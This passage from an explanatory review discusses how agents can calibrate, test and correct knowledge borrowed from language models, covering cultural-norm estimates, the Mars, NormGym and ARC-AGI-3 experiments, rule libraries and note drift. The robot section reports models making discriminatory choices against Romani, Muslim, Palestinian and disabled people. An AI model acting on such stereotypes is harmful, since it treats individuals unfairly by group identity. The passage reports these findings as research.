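The best multiplier is the slope of the line that predicts the true differences from the stated ones with the smallest squared error:

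slope = correlation × (spread of true differences / spread of stated differences) = correlation / compression ratio

Here the compression ratio is the size of the model's differences divided by the size of the survey's. For GPT-5 the slope is about 0.27 / 0.49 = 0.55, so the agent should roughly halve the differences GPT-5 states. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

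Suppose an agent knows the worldwide average rating of some behaviour, and GPT-5's estimate for one society is 0.40 points below that average. The table compares four ways to use that estimate. Errors are relative to those of an agent that always uses the worldwide average.

| Use of the stated difference | Estimated difference | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 100% |
| Accept it | −0.40 | 98% |
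| Stretch it to full size | −0.82 | 146% |
| Shrink it by the slope | −0.22 | 93% |

Stretching is much worse than ignoring the society. In general, its squared error is 2 − 2 × correlation, so it is more accurate than ignoring the society only when the correlation is above 0.5. GPT-5 reached that level for kissing and flirting, where the stated differences deserve more weight.

These figures are approximate because they combine averages over 150 quite different scenarios, and a ratio of averages isn't the average of the ratios. The agent also needs a reliable worldwide average, and survey data would be a better source for that than the models, because all four rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average.

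### When a group's average becomes a stereotype

Agents usually meet individuals, and even an accurate group average may not describe them. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested what happens when a robot's prompt includes someone's nationality, religion, disability or other personal characteristics. They used a common method for controlling robots, in which the language model assigns a probability to each available option and the robot takes the most likely one. One prompt described an office-cleaning robot that had to predict whether a room was clean, acceptable or dirty from only a short description of the room's occupant.

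GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" one. Both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. The model also assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose a disgusted facial expression for meeting Iraqi, Muslim, Jewish or Christian people, and rated Palestinians and Muslims as high security risks. But both models also gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people.

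These were tests of the models' choices, with no physical robot, and both models are now old. An earlier study by Hundt and colleagues tested an existing robot-control algorithm that used a model for matching images to words. The algorithm chose women as "doctors" significantly less often than men. More recently, *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) also reports bias when a model chooses a robot's route from a request that includes details such as the user's age and ethnicity.

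Such effects can be hard to notice one decision at a time, because each choice may look reasonable even when the choices together treat groups differently. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives agents different personas and compares their choices in otherwise identical everyday situations. It covers 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and finds broad patterns across them.

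A designer can avoid some of this by naming the place and situation in the query and leaving out the person's identity. For example, a robot guiding a wheelchair user can request a stair-free route without describing the user. It can ask the person directly about individual preferences, such as how close it should stand.

### Checking an answer before an agent uses it

Suppose a reception robot in Algiers needs to know whether people mind others eating in a waiting room. Its designer should name Algeria and the waiting room in the query, and ask for the spread of opinion as well as the average. The designer should then repeat the query in Arabic and English, with different wordings, with the answer options reversed, and in the format the robot will use. The designer can also ask the model the same versions about several other countries. If rewording the question changes the answer as much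 as changing the country does, the robot shouldn't rely on the part of the answer specific to Algeria.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Of the four models in the 90-society study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most repeatable estimates of how societies differ, but those estimates correlated least with the survey. The designer therefore also needs local data. If a survey covers the behaviour, its result can replace the model's answer. If it covers only similar behaviours, the designer can use them to measure the model's errors and calculate how far to shrink its estimates of the differences between societies.

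Local people are a better source than their small numbers might suggest. In the 90-society study, about a fifth of the variation among the survey's averages was sampling noise, and a typical average came from 54 people. If every average had come from 54, the answers of n randomly chosen local people would predict roughly this share of the true variation between societies:

n / (n + 54 × 0.2 / 0.8) = n / (n + 13.5)

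That is 7% for one person, 13% for two and 43% for ten. By the same measure, GPT-5's estimates predict about 9%, so on a typical everyday norm, asking GPT-5 how a society differs from the rest is about as informative as asking one or two people who live there.

When a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the designer should ask local people, including those the local majority treats badly, even if the model's answers match the survey. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, found that models that represent more cultures are more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs. Some models' answers supported the view, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. A home assistant that learned this norm accurately could report a woman's movements to her husband.

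## Testing borrowed knowledge in unfamiliar settings and correcting it

A survey can show whether people in Algeria mind others eating in waiting rooms, but it won't cover the habits of one clinic, or its door that opens only when someone lifts the handle. An agent has to learn such things while working there and notice when they contradict the expectations it got from the language model.

Success in a familiar game is weak evidence that an agent can test and correct borrowed knowledge. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules, and it answered 81% correctly without playing. When an agent does well in Crafter with help from such a model, as ELLM did, much of its success may come from the model's training data.

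### A test with four arms

An experimenter can separate prior knowledge from learning by running the agent under four conditions. The agent first plays a familiar game alone, then with the language model's help. Next, it plays with the same help in a *counter-commonsense environment*, a version of the game whose rules the experimenter has changed so that ordinary knowledge misleads. Finally, it plays the changed game with the new rules written in the prompt.

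| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Familiar game, without and with the language model | How much the model helps when its knowledge fits |
| Familiar and altered game, both with the language model | How much the agent loses when that knowledge stops fitting |
| Altered game with the language model, without and with the new rules | How much of the loss comes from not knowing the rules |

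Supplying the rules may not restore the agent's full performance. The agent may fail to use them, or the altered game may be harder for any agent. Running the learner in the altered game without the language model helps to distinguish these explanations, and also shows whether the model's advice is worse than no advice.

### Mars: Crafter with different rules

Tang and colleagues built a set of altered worlds called Mars from Crafter's existing objects. Changes to the terrain can put trees beside sand or make lava safe to walk on. Changes to the survival rules can make cows attack or zombies good to eat. Changes to the crafting rules can make stone yield diamonds when mined or make a table require two diamonds instead of wood. A program checks that all 22 of Crafter's achievements remain possible.

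One of the agents, ReAct, was GPT-4, prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting and told that some of the game's mechanics differed from Minecraft's. The researchers also tested DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner with no language model. They trained it for a million steps in each world, and separately moved a copy trained in ordinary Crafter to the altered worlds. The table shows average rewards, with one point for each achievement and plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost.

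| What changed | ReAct | DreamerV3, trained in the same world | DreamerV3, trained in ordinary Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Crafting | 5.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Survival and crafting | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| All three | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

ReAct earned almost no reward in the world where everything changed, but misleading knowledge can't explain the whole drop. That world seems to be harder in itself, since DreamerV3 also did badly there after a million steps of practice. The world with altered survival and crafting rules gives clearer evidence that misleading knowledge hurt ReAct. DreamerV3 learned that world nearly as well as ordinary Crafter, while ReAct's reward fell from 7.7 to 1.5.

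When the researchers put that world's rules in the prompt, ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, regaining a little over half of what it had lost. Its overall score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. This score averages the success rates for the 22 achievements on a logarithmic scale, so an agent that always unlocked half of them and never the others would score only 9%.

GPT-4 also had trouble applying rules it had identified. In one recorded case, it identified that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for the table. Adding ordinary Crafter's rules to the prompt reduced ReAct's reward in the world with altered crafting from 5.0 to 1.8. The same rules made almost no difference in ordinary Crafter, where GPT-4 had presumably already learned most of them.

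The last column of the table shows that a learner's own experience can also mislead it. DreamerV3 had no language model, yet a copy trained only in ordinary Crafter did much worse in every altered world. Skilled human players also arrived with habits from Crafter, but they earned rewards of 16 to 18 after five episodes of practice in the altered worlds.

Mars doesn't include all four arms for any one agent. ReAct can't play without a language model to choose its actions, and DreamerV3 learns so differently that it is only a rough substitute. ELLM would suit the test better because its learner can run with or without the language model's suggestions. Its reward fell from 5.0 in ordinary Crafter to 1.0 with everything changed, but Tang and colleagues didn't report results for the same learner without the suggestions.

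### Newer models in worlds without familiar rules

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models are much better at working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Most of the evidence comes from tests that remove familiar cues, whereas Mars keeps them but makes them misleading.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared people with five models from 2025, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. A player explores a world without reward, then has to predict hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a given arrangement. People did better than all five models in every world and on every type of task.

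The comparison favors people, because the human figure is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. But people also explored differently. They used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and see what would happen. Each model used less than 7% of its actions on both together, and Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat many of their earlier actions, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. The models also often kept using a rule they had learned during exploration after noticing that the test contradicted it.

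By September 2026, the best models had overtaken people on a similar test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games that avoid language and outside knowledge and require only basic concepts, such as objects. Players get no instructions and must discover both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%. In another run, at a different reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed the same level. Those people came from a group of about 500 members of the public.

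The agent's score depended heavily on its memory. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and compressed long histories. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and no randomness, unlike most settings where people would use an agent.

These results are strong evidence that language models can learn new rules from experience. They provide less evidence about whether a model will give up a strong belief it already held, because a model has much weaker expectations about what a coloured square in ARC-AGI-3 does than about what lava does. A current model would probably do far better than GPT-4 on Mars, but its performance could still drop more than a person's when familiar names are misleading.

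### NormGym: learning a group's norms from its reactions

Players can learn a game's rules from the results of their actions. Social norms are harder to discover because a forbidden action still works, and only other people's reactions show that it was wrong. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn norms from such feedback. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or other public place with several other agents and has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies to everyone, and a red X appears on any agent that breaks it.

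The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't recall them. They govern where agents may go, how and when they may move, how they queue, and who may use doors or seats. For example, a norm might forbid a marked area or require a zigzag queue. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and updates a written guess after every step. The researchers then test the final guess, unchanged, in new episodes. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and an episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both errands without a violation.

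| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| DQN trained on each norm (better version) | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands, so most of its failures were norm violations. In the last arm of the four-arm test, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, and its success rate in the same layout more than doubled. This differs from the result in Mars, where GPT-4 often failed to use rules that were in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew it, and its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

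The human figure shows that people can learn the norms, but it overstates how well a typical person would do, because the table counts only the best performance under each norm. Fifty people each played under two of the 25 norms, so about four people played under each.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then changed little, although the agents kept breaking the norms. A guess was most likely to improve after the newcomer's own violation. It improved less after another agent's violation and hardly at all when other agents behaved acceptably. Most of the people in the study said they had relied mainly on watching others or equally on both kinds of evidence.

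In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents mustn't move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it observed 173 such moves, none of which drew a red X, but it kept the guess until it received a penalty itself. Every violation in NormGym draws an immediate penalty, so one of those moves was enough to refute the guess. Even if the group had punished only 5% of violations, the chance of seeing 173 in a row go unpunished would have been

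0.95¹⁷³ ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,000.

The design of the agent's memory may explain part of this failure. The prompt kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so it soon lost older examples of acceptable behaviour. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so a typical prompt still contained around 30 counterexamples. A designer could keep a count of unpunished actions and have a program check each new guess against it.

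### Libraries of rules

An agent can correct a language model's knowledge without changing the model, by writing down what it learns and consulting those notes before it acts. Tang and colleagues tested this in Mars by having GPT-4 review the recent history after each small task and add any new rules to a library. When the crafting rules were altered, this agent earned 5.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a similar agent that stored only successful plans. Both agents earned close to nothing when everything was changed.

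After five episodes, the library contained at most 28% of the true rules, and at most 68% of its entries were correct. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 also judged which entries matched. Coverage was low partly because GPT-4 didn't try actions it predicted would fail. In a world where mining a diamond block by hand gave coal, it didn't try this because mining diamonds normally takes an iron pickaxe. The agent once mined such a block by accident and received coal, but GPT-4 recorded what it had predicted, that mining diamond gives diamond.

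Storing successful plans can also preserve a mistake. In one world, wood came from grass. An agent that had planned to chop down a tree happened to mine grass on the way, got wood, and saved the tree-chopping plan as a success.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the language model's wrong predictions. Before each action, the model predicts whether the action will succeed, and the system compares the prediction with the result. The model then proposes rules from the agent's history, such as that making a tool fails when no table is nearby, and turns them into short programs. These programs can override the model's later predictions. The system also records which materials each item requires and where the agent has seen things.

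To keep the library small, the system repeatedly adds the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose the model has made ten wrong predictions. Rule A would correct six of them, rule B would correct four of those six and one other, and rule C would correct the remaining three. The system picks A first and then C, because C adds three corrections and B adds only one. This count doesn't subtract the correct predictions that a new rule would turn into errors, so a designer should check for those too.

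On Mars, Zhou and colleagues report success rates 16.1% to 51.6% higher than those of earlier methods, and scores at least 61.7% higher. Their approach keeps what the language model gets right and uses the agent's experience to learn the exceptions. That suits Mars, where most ordinary knowledge still holds. But the approach predicts only whether an action will succeed, not what a successful action will produce, which may also be unexpected in Mars.

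### A world model that the agent can run and revise

An agent can even keep its whole understanding of the environment as a program. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a language model writes code that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Whenever the model revises the code, the harness can replay every past action and list the predictions that are now wrong. The agent then searches for a plan by running the program, which uses no moves in the real game. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

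On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness that also lets it run programs and keep notes. The score combines how many levels the model completes with how many actions it takes compared with people. The researchers then removed parts of Schema and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

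| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No comparison with predictions while acting | 52.4% |

Comparing predictions with results mattered most. In one game, the agent assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, as in everyday life. Without the comparison, it continued for 42 actions after the first sign of a problem, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. The replay catches revisions that fit the newest evidence at the expense of the old. In another game, a revision improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%.

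Code was also easier to keep organized over long runs. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, while a version that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of them. The agent learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

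An explicit program may matter less for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without Schema, although in ARC Prize's tests it wrote its notes in a compact, code-like shorthand for objects and rules. The two results came from different models and different sets of games, so they don't show which approach is better.

If the same action always has the same result, one wrong prediction is proof of an error. But in the simulated coffee shop described earlier, a single slow day wouldn't show that cleanliness has no effect on customers. An agent in such a setting needs a program that predicts probabilities, and it should revise the program only when the results as a whole become unlikely given its predictions.

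### Retraining, and trusting the prior less

Developers can also *fine-tune* the language model itself, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Li and colleagues tested whether this would help a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, learn norms better. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with three episodes per norm. Training it both to choose acceptable actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. Training on either skill alone achieved almost nothing, and no fine-tuned version learned much more from other agents' behaviour than the original model did. The experiment covered only one small model, so larger ones may gain more.

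That experiment tried to teach a general skill. Fine-tuning a model on the facts of one environment is easier, but it is a clumsy way to correct an agent that works in several, because a model that has learned from one Mars world that stone contains diamonds will be wrong in the next. If the correction is stored in a library or a program instead, the agent can apply it only where it is true, and a person can delete it. Training an agent from scratch without a language model also takes a lot of practice. The DQN agents in NormGym practised each norm for a million steps and still did far worse than Claude Opus 5 did after 200, so a language model can be useful even where none of the rules are in its training text.

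An agent that finds one of the language model's claims to be false should also become more doubtful about claims it hasn't tested. Suppose that 10% of the model's claims fail in an ordinary world and 70% fail in an altered one, and that the agent starts out 95% sure that its world is ordinary. Each failure multiplies the odds of an altered world by seven, so the first raises its probability from 5% to about 27%.

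| Failed claims so far | Probability that the world is altered | Chance that the next claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 87% |
| 1 | 27% | 74% |
| 2 | 72% | 47% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. After two failures, the agent should treat the model's next claim as a guess and test it whenever testing is easy. Hitting a diamond block by hand takes one action and would have revealed the rule that GPT-4 missed. Each claim that holds divides the odds by three, so the agent can also regain trust in the model.

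The agent should track the model's accuracy separately for each kind of knowledge. In a Mars world with altered crafting rules, the model's claims about terrain are still accurate, and an agent that distrusted all the model's claims would lose this useful information. Similarly, a robot may find that a model is reliable about where people keep knives but poor at predicting how close they like others to stand.

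### Passing corrections on

The 2022 proposal described agents that would share their corrections so that they don't have to repeat one another's mistakes. The simplest way to share corrections is to pass on written notes. But a language model changes a note slightly each time it rewrites it, and these changes add up if they go in the same direction.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a language model a text written by a person, passed its new version to another copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They ran chains from 20 starting texts with six models and tracked how rude, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

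Texts that started out different tended to become alike. The researchers describe this with a straight line fitted to the results:

value after 50 steps = a + s × value at the start

If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains settle at a / (1 − s), which they call an *attractor*, and 1 − s measures how strongly it pulls. For example, if a is 8 and s is 0.2 for difficulty, measured in years of schooling, the attractor is 10 years. A text that starts at 20 years falls to 12 after one chain and 10.4 after two, while one that starts at 5 rises to 9 and then 9.8.

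The pull was weakest when the models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it. Rudeness disappeared quickest. The direction of change sometimes depended on the model, as GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. The result of a single step also didn't always predict the result of several. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

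These are older models, and the researchers measured style, not whether facts survived. The results still suggest caution with corrections, because corrections contradict what a language model would expect. As models rewrite a note that stone yields diamonds, they could gradually change it to fit common sense, much as GPT-4 changed coal to diamond in its own record. Agents can avoid this by copying notes exactly. They can also send the observations behind a rule, so that the receiver can check the rule by replaying them, as Schema does with its own history.

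Sharing also makes a group more uniform. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), ten agents wrote stories for ten rounds, each drawing on its neighbours' previous stories. The stories grew more alike, fastest when every agent could read every other agent's work. The results are preliminary, with five runs for each arrangement. If corrections spread the same way, a well-connected group would adopt them quickly whether or not they were true. A false one, like the earlier warning about green blocks, would then leave fewer agents doing anything that could expose it.

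A correction that is right in one place can also do harm in another. A rule about zigzag queues that holds in one simulated shop, or a rule about where to stand that may hold in one clinic, might not hold elsewhere. Agents that share such rules should record where and when each one was observed, and agents in other places should treat them as suggestions to test.
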